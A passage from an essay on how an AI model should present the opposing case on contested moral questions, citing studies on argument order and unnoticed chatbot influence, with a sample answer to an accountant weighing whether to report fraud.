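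On a contested value question, the model should normally not rebut the dissent. It can give its reasons in the verdict and let the opposing case end with its own conclusion. A rebuttal would put the accountant back in the position Mill warned about, hearing her opponents only through her teacher. Research on two-sided messages suggests it might also earn the model more trust than it deserves. The model should still correct false factual claims before they get into the dissent.

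The evidence on order is mixed. In Koehler's economics experiment, people were more willing to let expert opinion guide policy when the comment that agreed with the statement came first (3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale), but the order didn't change how much agreement they saw. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the AI judge usually favoured whichever side spoke second. Putting the verdict first makes sense mainly because a user who stops reading early will still see the recommendation. If the dissent contains something they should check before acting, the verdict should mention it too.

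Whether to show the dissent or just offer it should depend on the stakes. In the University of Southern Denmark's *Hvordan håndterer ChatGPT moralske dilemmaer* (2023), Ostermaier advises users to ask ChatGPT for the cons if it has given them the pros, to check with another chatbot and perhaps to talk to other people. This is good advice, but most participants in his experiment didn't think the chatbot had influenced them, so they would have had little reason to follow it. When a mistake would be serious, the model should therefore show the dissent unasked. When the model only offers the dissent, it should name the objection. "The main argument against this is that you haven't seen all the accounts. Would you like the full case?" is more useful than "Would you like another perspective?"

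An answer to the accountant that follows these proposals might read:

"Your confidentiality agreement may not stop you from reporting fraud to a regulator, but it's worth checking this with a lawyer. I would report it, because clients are still losing money and have no way of knowing. I would first find out whether a subcontractor did the work, since that would change my advice. I recommended reporting in seven of ten attempts. In the other three I advised silence, because you have seen only part of the accounts and can't take back an accusation. If you are wrong, you and innocent colleagues could lose your jobs. On this view, you should leave it to the auditors, whom the company pays to find fraud and who can see records that you can't."
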